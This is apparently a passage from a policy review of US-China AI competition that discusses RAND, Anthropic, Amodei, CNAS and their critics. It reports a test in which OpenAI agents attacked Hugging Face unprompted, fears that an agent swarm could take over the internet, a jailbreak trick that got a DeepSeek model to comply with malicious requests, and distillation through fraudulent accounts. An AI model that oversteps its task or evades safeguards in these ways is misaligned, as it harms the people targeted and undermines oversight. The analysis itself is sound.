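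Some of the spending might pay for itself. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats accidents as a normal part of using AI and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive one. If avoiding damage let a country grow one percentage point faster each year, its economy would be about 22 per cent larger after 20 years than otherwise. Jackson's argument is based on scenarios, though, and nobody yet knows how much damage AI accidents will do.

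Keeping options open can also be risky, because some of them expire. Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, compares seven broad strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each depends on unsettled assumptions. He warns against committing to one too early or too late. An agreement with China, for example, may be easier to enforce while AGI still seems far away, so a government that waited for more certainty could lose the chance.

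### How China might read it

The reviewer accuses Frelinger and Mueller of mirror-imaging, which here means assuming that Chinese leaders think about stability the way RAND does. Beijing might see hardened American data centres as preparation for a bid to dominate the world. That suspicion would be reasonable, because a country planning such a bid would also protect its laboratories before making it.

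Mueller partly answers this in his 2025 chapter, where he suggests reassuring a rival through transparency or shared technology. Frelinger and Mueller also say they do not want to define AGI too precisely, since most of their argument applies to any very advanced AI. The loose definition suits Rideout, which does not require either government to judge when the other is about to cross a threshold and then attack. Its intelligence centre would look for dangerous applications. Some, such as a new fleet of drones, require factories and tests that spies or satellites may notice. A cyberweapon may leave no such trace, and the reviewer doubts that American intelligence would reliably detect one in advance.

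Beijing would probably find the strategy's countermeasures against Chinese military AI more threatening than its dispersed data centres. Dispersed data centres are like missile submarines, which protect a country's forces without weakening anyone else's. The countermeasures are more like missile defences, because they could deprive China of weapons that it relies on to deter an attack. The nuclear standoff became less dangerous when both sides' forces could survive an attack. The Cold War comparison therefore implies that the United States should accept, and perhaps even welcome, Chinese data centres that it could not sabotage, which Washington may not like.

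There is a little evidence of how Chinese scholars receive RAND's work, though it concerns another paper. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make this possible. When a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese version, Yuan (2026) wrote that its editors were most struck by the "limited but meaningful basis for cooperation" the paper found between the two countries. These were academics responding favourably to a paper about shared interests, and Chinese military officers may respond less favourably to one that proposes countermeasures against their weapons.

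## Anthropic's case for keeping an American lead

Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to withstand a Chinese lead in AI. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues that Washington can still prevent one. Anthropic expects "transformative AI", which it describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre, by 2028. The company thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by then if it acts now.

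### Two versions of 2028

In the first of the paper's two scenarios, American officials have closed the gaps in their chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. Chinese laboratories take until 2029 or 2030 to match a model that an American company releases in 2028. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, Chinese companies sell to a few autocracies, and the United States can press China for concessions on AI rules and trade.

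In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers get into more foreign infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across poorer countries, running models that are second-rate but good enough.

The scenarios differ mainly in what Washington does. China's chip industry is weak in both, so neither covers Kyle Chan's worry that export controls could push China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and have still not caught up. AI doesn't escape human control in either scenario, although the company regards that as a serious risk.

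Anthropic's first reason for wanting a lead is political. Needing people to carry out surveillance and repression has always limited authoritarian governments, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Katzke and Futerman worry about a similar danger that Anthropic's scenarios leave out, which is that whoever commanded a superintelligence in the United States could use it against other Americans.

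The second reason is military. Anthropic says that China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and combines software flaws. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used the flaws before anyone repaired them. Deployment within weeks is plausible for hacking but much less so for drones, which also require minerals, factories and trained units, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) points out.

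The third reason is safety. When rivals are evenly matched, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories already take fewer precautions. By 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

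These figures are a good reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies would be more careful if China were further behind. American companies also compete with each other, and in Anthropic's good scenario several American laboratories are still at the frontier. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take full safety precautions only when it is far ahead of its nearest rival, and Anthropic's nearest rivals are American.

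### Why compute comes first

Anthropic treats compute as the decisive input. For more than a decade, AI models have become more capable as the computing power used to train them has grown. Better algorithms help too, but researchers find them by running experiments, which also need chips. As AI models take over more of the research, a country with more chips will in effect have more researchers. Talent and data matter, but in the company's view they are of little use without enough compute.

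Governments can also withhold chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to chips and chip-making tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, went further in a July 2026 letter, writing that China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips, according to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), a Brazilian news report that quotes the letter.

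The success of DeepSeek's cheap model in January 2025 is the obvious counterexample. Amodei argued at the time, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that it made the controls more important. The 2028 paper's fuller explanation is that Chinese laboratories have found two ways around their shortage.

One way for Chinese companies to get around American export controls is to get access to restricted chips anyway. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent access to the chips over the internet, because American law restricts only their sale. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres.

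The other is distillation, training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts, put huge numbers of questions to American models and train their own models on the answers. This takes far less computing power than developing the same ability from scratch.

A rival explanation is that Chinese engineers have become very good at working with fewer chips. Both explanations fit the small gap seen so far, and Washington has not tested them by closing the loopholes. Doing so should widen the gap to a year or more if Anthropic is right, and change it much less if Anthropic is wrong.

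*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of religious certainty and of ignoring contrary evidence. The way Anthropic's paper treats Chinese opinion gives the charge some support. Anthropic quotes Chinese executives who say they badly need American chips and treats this as confirmation that export controls work, but suggests that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are probably trying to influence Washington. Executives who want to buy chips also have a motive to stress how much they need them.

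### What Anthropic asks for and what it stands to gain

The company makes three requests:

- **Chips.** Washington should spend more on catching smugglers, stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chip-making equipment and its maintenance. The House of Representatives passed a bill on foreign data centres by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but by May the Senate had not.
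- **Distillation.** Congress should make clear that these attacks are illegal, and help American laboratories to share information about them with each other and with the government.
- **Exports.** The government should promote American AI abroad, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

The first measure would support the second, since a laboratory needs a certain amount of compute to distil a model well. In his July letter, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open models, though he thinks they may carry more risk than closed ones because it is hard for their developers to monitor them or enforce safeguards.

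All three measures would help Anthropic's business. Chinese models compete with Claude on price, distillation copies what the company sells, and export promotion would help it find customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* charges more broadly that technology companies promote talk of a race because it serves their interests.

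Anthropic has also given up some business for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. Other companies gain from the opposite policy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied the White House for permission to sell chips to China.

### Others who want a lead

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", shares Anthropic's aim of spreading American AI abroad. But President Trump describes a contest with an end. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Anthropic's paper says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest over the best models, their use at home, their spread abroad and political stability during the economic upheaval.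 If so, the United States has to keep its lead for as long as the contest lasts, which is harder than getting there first.

Writers who don't sell AI models have reached related conclusions. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a two-year lead so that it could use part of that time for safety work. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends that Washington compete to stay ahead while negotiating with Beijing over shared dangers, since China will eventually develop advanced AI even if it stays behind.

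*Contain and Verify: The Endgame of US-China AI Competition*, by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States needs more than a lead. It could build powerful AI first, and safely, and still be in danger when China built it later, so a good outcome might require stopping China from ever reaching a certain level of AI capability. This argument exposes a weakness in Anthropic's first scenario, where China gets each new capability a year or two late. That delay gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have equally good tools, but it helps much less against a capability with no known defence, which would be just as dangerous after the delay.

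### How large the lead is

There are several estimates of the American lead, and they measure different things.

| What the estimate compares | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, April 2026 | United States ahead by several months or more | Chan |
| Best models, May 2026 | United States ahead by at least several months | Anthropic |
| Best models, June 2026 | 3, 6 or 18 months, depending on whom one asks | Edelman |
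| Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 | 4 per cent of Nvidia's | Analysis cited by Anthropic |
| Each country's compute, if Washington tightens its controls | United States has about 11 times as much | Study cited by Anthropic |

The last two rows make the American lead look far larger than the first three do. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, estimates that the US currently has about ten times as much compute as China, and that this is worth a lead of one to two years. Anthropic hopes for a lead of about that length. The observed gap between models is shorter, which Anthropic attributes to smuggling, rented chips and distillation.

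The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia is limited because it covers only those two companies' production. It leaves out the American chips that Chinese laboratories already use and chips from other Chinese makers. Nvidia's production also includes chips for customers all over the world. Licensed sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200 processors, add to the uncertainty, because a licence does not show how many chips have arrived or which laboratories have them. Anthropic's bad scenario includes Chinese companies buying American chips under licence, which current policy already allows.

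An estimate of the American lead in months usually means the time China takes to match what an American model could do on release. It can miss models that a company keeps for its own use, and it depends on which tests are used. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) says that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures. Bauschard asks which capabilities a lead covers and whether the other side can counter them. The United States could have the better model for mathematics while China used AI in more factories.

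Past gaps also can't show how long a future lead would last. If AI begins to speed up its own development, as Anthropic expects, a six-month lead could mean a much larger gap in capability in 2028 than it does today.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Four months after the paper appeared, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

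He proposes three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, including China. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take longer to make each model safe.

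According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. To give them room to do so, he wants their lead to be "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Anthropic can therefore ask for both a lead and a slower pace, because chip controls and penalties for distillation would create a lead that pacing would then use up.

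The two policies are compatible in principle. If American laboratories are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese laboratories carry on as before, the two sides will be level after a year, and the Americans will have had six extra months to study their models. Stopping completely for six months would give them the same extra time. If China's speed does not change, American laboratories cannot gain more extra time than their lead without falling behind.

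Amodei says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, which matches the lead of 12 to 24 months in the 2028 paper. But today's lead is probably shorter than that, and the swarm he fears could arrive in 2027, before new controls had done much to lengthen the lead. The companies could safely use up only part of the lead, because using all of it would produce the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic considers most dangerous for safety.

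AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a way to make the lead last longer. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil and less to steal, so they slow down too. If halving the American pace cut China's by a quarter, a six-month lead would last two years and provide a year of extra time. The effect depends on the copying that Anthropic wants to stop. Without distillation, Chinese laboratories would progress more slowly overall, but an American slowdown would hold them back less.

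*America First*, a Substack essay, asks whether the United States could pace its companies alone, given claims that China could not overtake it. Amodei's July letter made a strong version of this claim. If China cannot surpass American models without American chips, effective chip controls would allow a much longer slowdown than the present lead suggests. His September warning that Chinese projects could pull ahead makes sense if chips get past the controls, or if American laboratories slow so much that even a rival with far fewer chips could pass them.

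Some critics oppose any slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". Treasury Secretary Bessent had already ruled out a pause, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a think tank that reported his remark, argues that the administration should nevertheless discuss pacing with China. Under Amodei's rule, American companies would speed up again before China passed them. They would need an accurate measure of the gap to know when to do so, and the estimates above range from 3 to 18 months.

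Bauschard objects that Amodei worries about AI escaping control until he turns to China, and then assumes it will obey the Chinese state. That is not quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes says that Chinese projects will run the risks of misalignment too. His stronger objection is that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to attack American AI projects or Taiwan before the lead became permanent. Katzke and Futerman make the same argument against a Manhattan Project for AI. Anthropic's paper says only that an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression.

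### The Chinese reply

Chinese state media took the two halves of Amodei's argument as evidence of bad faith. The Global Times, a party newspaper, said the essay presented a "Cold War playbook" for containing China as a discussion of safety. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, one of three Chinese researchers the Global Times consulted, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

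China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper also said that American efforts to hold China back had failed, citing the success of cheap models from DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi line.

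Xiang describes the plan accurately, since Amodei openly asks for both cooperation and containment. The Global Times is less accurate in saying the plan would shut China out of AI governance, because the third step depends on China taking part. China Daily's complaint about the club is harder to dismiss. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order, but in the second step companies in democracies would still set standards and speed limits without China.

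Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI and thinks everyone should have cheap access to it. He keeps working on models that he expects to make his skills obsolete, reasoning that other companies would build them anyway. Amodei makes much the same argument for building AI, which is that authoritarian powers would otherwise have it to themselves.

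*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that a country is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". Harsh language did not prevent talks in this case, although agreeing to talk is much easier than accepting second place. China Daily ended its attack by supporting the planned dialogue on AI safety, and the two governments agreed to open one later in September.

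*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will never sign a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently behind, and that Washington should be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Anthropic also expects a lead to give the United States bargaining power. But a threat can produce a deal only if the United States would withdraw it in return, and Amodei's plan relies on chip controls to keep the lead as large as possible. Washington would eventually have to decide whether to trade some of that lead for Chinese restraint.

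## CNAS on whether China is racing to AGI

In its proposals, Anthropic assumes that China wants the most capable AI and would overtake the United States if it had the chips. *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, examines whether and to what extent China is pursuing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, worked on China policy in Congress and on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president, according to *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), a summary of the paper in the Italian newspaper Il Quotidiano del Sud.

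Stokes defines AGI as AI that can perform at a human level "on a wide variety of tasks". This is a fairly low bar, and he distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. He assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, but not that China is trying to build it.

### A mixed answer

CNAS considers four ways of interpreting what is happening in China, and Stokes concludes that the country's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it may never.

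According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's summary, China has not made AGI a formal national goal, but some Chinese companies and institutions name it as a long-term aim, and the government's latest Five-Year Plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. China also seems to be taking a partly different technical route. It is investing heavily in "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). Some researchers think this work could produce "world models", which represent how the physical world behaves, and that these could lead to more general intelligence.

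This makes it hard to sort Chinese projects into those that pursue AGI and those that don't. A humanoid robot on a car assembly line looks like ordinary industrial policy, but a researcher who thinks general intelligence has to come from physical experience may see it as a step towards AGI. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) collects the views of a dozen specialists, including Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly through robotics, while Americans are more likely to expect software that rapidly improves itself. She suggests that each country imagines a version of AGI that suits what it already has, and so may fail to recognise what the other is building.

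### One sentence in the Five-Year Plan

China's fifteenth Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, guides national policy until 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that it is the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted chip sales. One sentence in the plan encourages work on several technologies, including AI agents and embodied AI, and says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

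Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit one in a major national policy document. The consultancy thinks the word "explore" may mean that Beijing is not convinced that scaling up today's models is the only route to more general AI. Beijing may also be reluctant to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

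Even the translation is uncertain. A participant in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, noted that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. It may be better translated as "general-purpose AI", meaning AI with many uses rather than AI that matches human abilities. If so, the sentence does not mention AGI. If the term does mean AGI, Beijing has used it for nine years without making AGI a formal goal.

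Another participant in the same discussion replied that the 2017 document was not a Five-Year Plan, and that a Five-Year Plan's priorities usually influence the criteria for promotion. That is a good reason to take the new sentence seriously. The term's meaning may also have changed since 2017, as American companies made AGI famous.

The plan is much more forceful about chips. In his April testimony to a House committee, published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) reports that the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. He describes China's attempt to build its own chip supply chain as "Manhattan Project-like". This crash programme is aimed at chips, which China would need both for an AGI race and to run AI in its hospitals and factories.

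### A programme centred on use

Chan argues that Beijing wants useful AI rather than AGI. He cites the AI Plus initiative, under which the government promotes AI in manufacturing, drug discovery, scientific research, education and public services. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a related initiative that covers only manufacturing and aims to modernise China's factories.

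Beijing is cautious about AGI but takes AI seriously. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson interviewed, says Chinese leaders care about AI far more than any other technology. He thinks Americans treat each new result as a clue to how close AGI is, while China's leaders don't have that end point in mind. Chan has noted in his newsletter that Beijing and Washington see similar stakes in quantum computing, fusion and space, which makes their different views of AGI more puzzling.

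Brookings describes three races that Chinese companies are running instead:

- **Efficiency.** Chinese laboratories try to get more out of fewer chips. Many of their models activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, and store numbers less precisely to save memory. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning tasks, probably with far less compute.
- **Adoption.** Companies give their models away so that others will build on them, then sell support and related services. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
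- **Physical integration.** Robotaxis from several Chinese companies are spreading to cities around the world. According to Chan, the robot maker Unitree produced more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped to set up laboratories where people operate robots to generate training data.

Beijing gives its own officials a similar message. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* reports that the state broadcaster, in its headline, told readers to "maintain an application-oriented approach". The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds the same priority in the Five-Year Plan, which favours practical uses of AI over an exclusive focus on the most advanced models.

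China may be emphasizing applications by choice or because it is short of chips and capital. According to Brookings, both are partly true. American Affairs warns Americans not to assume that China is settling for second best, and suggests that its focus on applications may be sincere. With more chips, a government that had been coping with a shortage might turn to AGI, whereas one that had chosen applications would run more AI in factories and public services.

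### Chinese companies that want AGI

Several of China's leading AI companies say they want AGI. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to the general lack of interest. Thompson says a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows that Liang is devoted to building AGI. The transcript strengthens the evidence about Liang because he had less reason to perform in private, although a founder still has a reason to sound ambitious to investors.

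Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another of Thompson's interviewees, thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, and calls himself an outlier for saying so. He points out that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal, and that other labs talk on earnings calls about unleashing AI that improves itself. Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human help.

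Chorzempa says these companies see themselves as fast followers, which can let American laboratories solve the hard safety and security problems first and then build on that work. A fast follower could reach AGI soon after the Americans without a national programme. But the plan is risky if the Americans have not solved those problems by then, or keep the solutions to themselves.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, goes further, arguing that the Chinese state now considers general intelligence "both attainable and necessary" and that Beijing has combined AGI research and everyday applications in a single state-directed project. If so, AI Plus and the pursuit of AGI are not alternatives. AI Plus includes scientific research, and AI that speeds up research could help to build better AI.

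The argument is weakest in its evidence for state direction. The Jamestown Foundation relies on company behaviour as well as policy documents, and companies can have ambitions of their own. DeepSeek's goal would become a national one if Beijing gave the company money, chips or protection to reach it. Until then, Liang's ambition is good evidence of what DeepSeek wants but weaker evidence of what the government wants.

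### What would tell the readings apart

Spending is the easiest evidence to check, and it weighs strongly against an all-out race today. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, roughly nine times Alibaba's annual figure. Alibaba's three-year plan is also only about a quarter of the $200 billion that the imaginary Chinese crash programme cost in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise. Embodied AI is a key target for the government's new $138 billion venture capital fund. These figures are weaker evidence of what China would like to do, because a company that wants AGI but can't raise the money will spend as little as one that doesn't want it.

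China's handling of scarce chips is more revealing, because the government has to set priorities. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 processors, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that expected AGI within a year or two, and expected the first country with it to dominate the world, would probably have bought every chip it could. Beijing was willing to slow its AI laboratories now to depend less on American suppliers later. Chan says Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023.

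The import limits are evidence against a sprint to AGI, but they would also make sense in a longer race. A country that expected AGI in the 2030s, and expected Washington to cut off its chips again, would build its own supply first. How Beijing allocates its domestic chips would be clearer evidence. Reserving a large share of Huawei's output for one laboratory's training runs would look like a national AGI programme, while sending most of the chips to cloud companies that serve ordinary customers would support Chan's reading.

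The openness of Chinese laboratories is also evidence against a crash programme, at least for now. Most of the leading ones publish their models' weights and detailed technical reports, which a state guarding a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow. The laboratories have commercial reasons for publishing, and those reasons could change. If several leading laboratories stopped publishing at about the same time, or their best researchers stopped appearing at conferences, outsiders would have grounds to suspect a change of policy.

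But a secret project could exist alongside the open ones. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, Stokes thinks AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme because chips, data centres, electricity and skilled engineers all have civilian uses. Finding them does not prove that a secret programme exists, and one could exist without being obvious.

Beijing's messages to its own officials are better evidence of its priorities than its messages to foreigners. A government that wanted to lull Washington might play down AGI abroad, but it would harm itself by misleading the officials who have to carry out its policy. Both the Politburo's message and the Five-Year Plan put using AI first. However, the state broadcaster's headline was public, so foreign governments could read it. The session also took place more than a year before Liang's comments leaked. If the Politburo held a session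 on AGI, or officials won promotion for progress towards it, the evidence for a state-led race would be much stronger.

On present evidence, Chan is probably right about the government's priorities and Chorzempa about some of the companies, which fits Stokes's description of a mixture. This judgement may soon be out of date, since a few decisions in Beijing could make the companies' goal the state's. Thompson writes that experts who once insisted China was not interested in AGI had become less certain by September 2026.

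### From a model to national power

Stokes's other main argument would apply even if both countries were racing. He says building AGI first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a government would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence.

The system must be able to do specific tasks that matter, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives, including human workers and simpler AI. A system that could design a missile as well as a team of engineers would add little if it cost more to run than the team, or if the country had no spare factory to build the missile. CNAS warns that this conversion could sometimes prove unworkable.

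Companies and government departments also have to adopt the system. RAND's work on "decisive economic advantage" explains why this matters for a lasting lead. The leader has to deploy its AI widely and reinvest the gains in better AI, so that each round widens the gap. If adoption stalls, the leader has less to reinvest and the rival has time to catch up.

A country with a weaker model could gain more from AI if its employers used the model more fully, as an invented example shows. Suppose American AI can do 30 per cent of the work in an economy at half the usual cost, but employers use it for only a fifth of that work. They save 3 per cent of total labour costs (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2). If Chinese AI can do only 20 per cent of the work, also at half the cost, but employers use it for half of that work, they save 5 per cent (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5).

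If adoption matters this much, AI Plus is itself a bid for national power. *America's AI Strategy*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that Washington may win "battles over benchmarks and chips" but lose the larger contest to spread AI safely through the world economy.

Stokes identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries. It could speed up economic growth, give one country more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape control on a large scale, or have political effects that follow from the other changes. Loss of control would hurt the country that built the system, and probably its rival too. The political effects could weaken the winner, for example if AGI destroyed jobs faster than people could find new ones. Stokes therefore wants the United States to prepare programmes to cushion the effects on society.

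China faces that problem as well. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, links to an article headlined "China Wants A.I. To Flourish, but Not at the Expense of Jobs", in which the CNAS researcher Ruby Scanlon says that the government "was really pushing this diffusion agenda". If the government fears unemployment, it may slow the AI adoption on which its strategy depends.

The conversion argument is weaker where AI can be used without waiting for factories or customers. A laboratory that built AGI could use it to develop its next model the same day, and a cyber command could use it to find software flaws almost as quickly. If AI research then sped up enough to produce superintelligence, slow adoption elsewhere might not matter. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks expect something like this, so they disagree with Stokes partly about how far and how fast AI would advance beyond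 the human level he uses to define AGI.

Even a superintelligence would have to produce something that works against a real opponent. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Bessent expects a Chinese superintelligence to be able to demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities, an idea that Sheehan said nuclear security specialists find very hard to accept. Sheehan doubts that crossing some threshold of superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage, though he thinks the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real.

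### If China got there first

CNAS divides the path to AGI into four phases: both states pursue it, one comes close, one has it alone, and then both have it. Going by Stokes's account of Beijing's priorities, even the first phase has only partly begun. He warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI emerged gradually or out of sight, so neither government would know which decisions it faced.

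Stokes considers how the United States could respond if China seemed about to get AGI first. The options range from diplomacy and faster American development, through espionage and cyber operations, to military strikes on the infrastructure AGI would need. The South China Morning Post reported this under a headline about the United States being urged to consider strikes. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, Stokes replied on X that analysing an option is not the same as recommending it. In the paper, he calls strikes the option with the greatest risk of escalation and doubts they would work, because a system spread across many sites could be copied or moved.

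The paper recommends that officials rehearse deciding whether, when and how to block a Chinese AGI programme. It also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first. Stokes says that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technical secrets systematically, and that they might have to learn how.

Preparing for these possibilities is reasonable even if they are unlikely, but the preparations could change the Chinese intentions that Stokes describes. If Beijing believed that Washington would use force to stop a Chinese AGI, it would have a strong reason to treat AGI as a matter of survival, which it does not seem to do now. Stokes also recommends putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China, where each government could at least ask what the other is trying to build.

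## The argument that the race is largely an American construction

CNAS found that Beijing has not made AGI a formal national goal, though some Chinese companies want to build it. Several critics go further, arguing that the race to AGI is mainly an American story and that many of the people who tell it benefit from it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, makes this case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper he posted online in May 2025.

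### How Washington came to see a race

The story of a race began in 2017, when China's cabinet published a development plan that aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed at once. Transformer describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as important as the space race.

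Companies soon used the idea to seek government money and argue against regulation. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

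*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh to argue that talk of an AI race carries its own risks, whether or not anyone is racing. The 2019 paper adds that such talk makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, says that race rhetoric grew in these years from a "sporadic talking point" into an institutional position, and that companies used it to oppose competition and privacy rules.

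The more specific idea of a race to AGI came partly from people who were worried about AI safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, traces American chip controls to "compute governance", the proposal that governments could keep AI safe by restricting the hardware. Triolo says its supporters first wanted to stop anyone from misusing AI, then shifted their attention to China around 2021 and 2022. The Biden administration imposed its first sweeping controls in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared a month later, more officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance.

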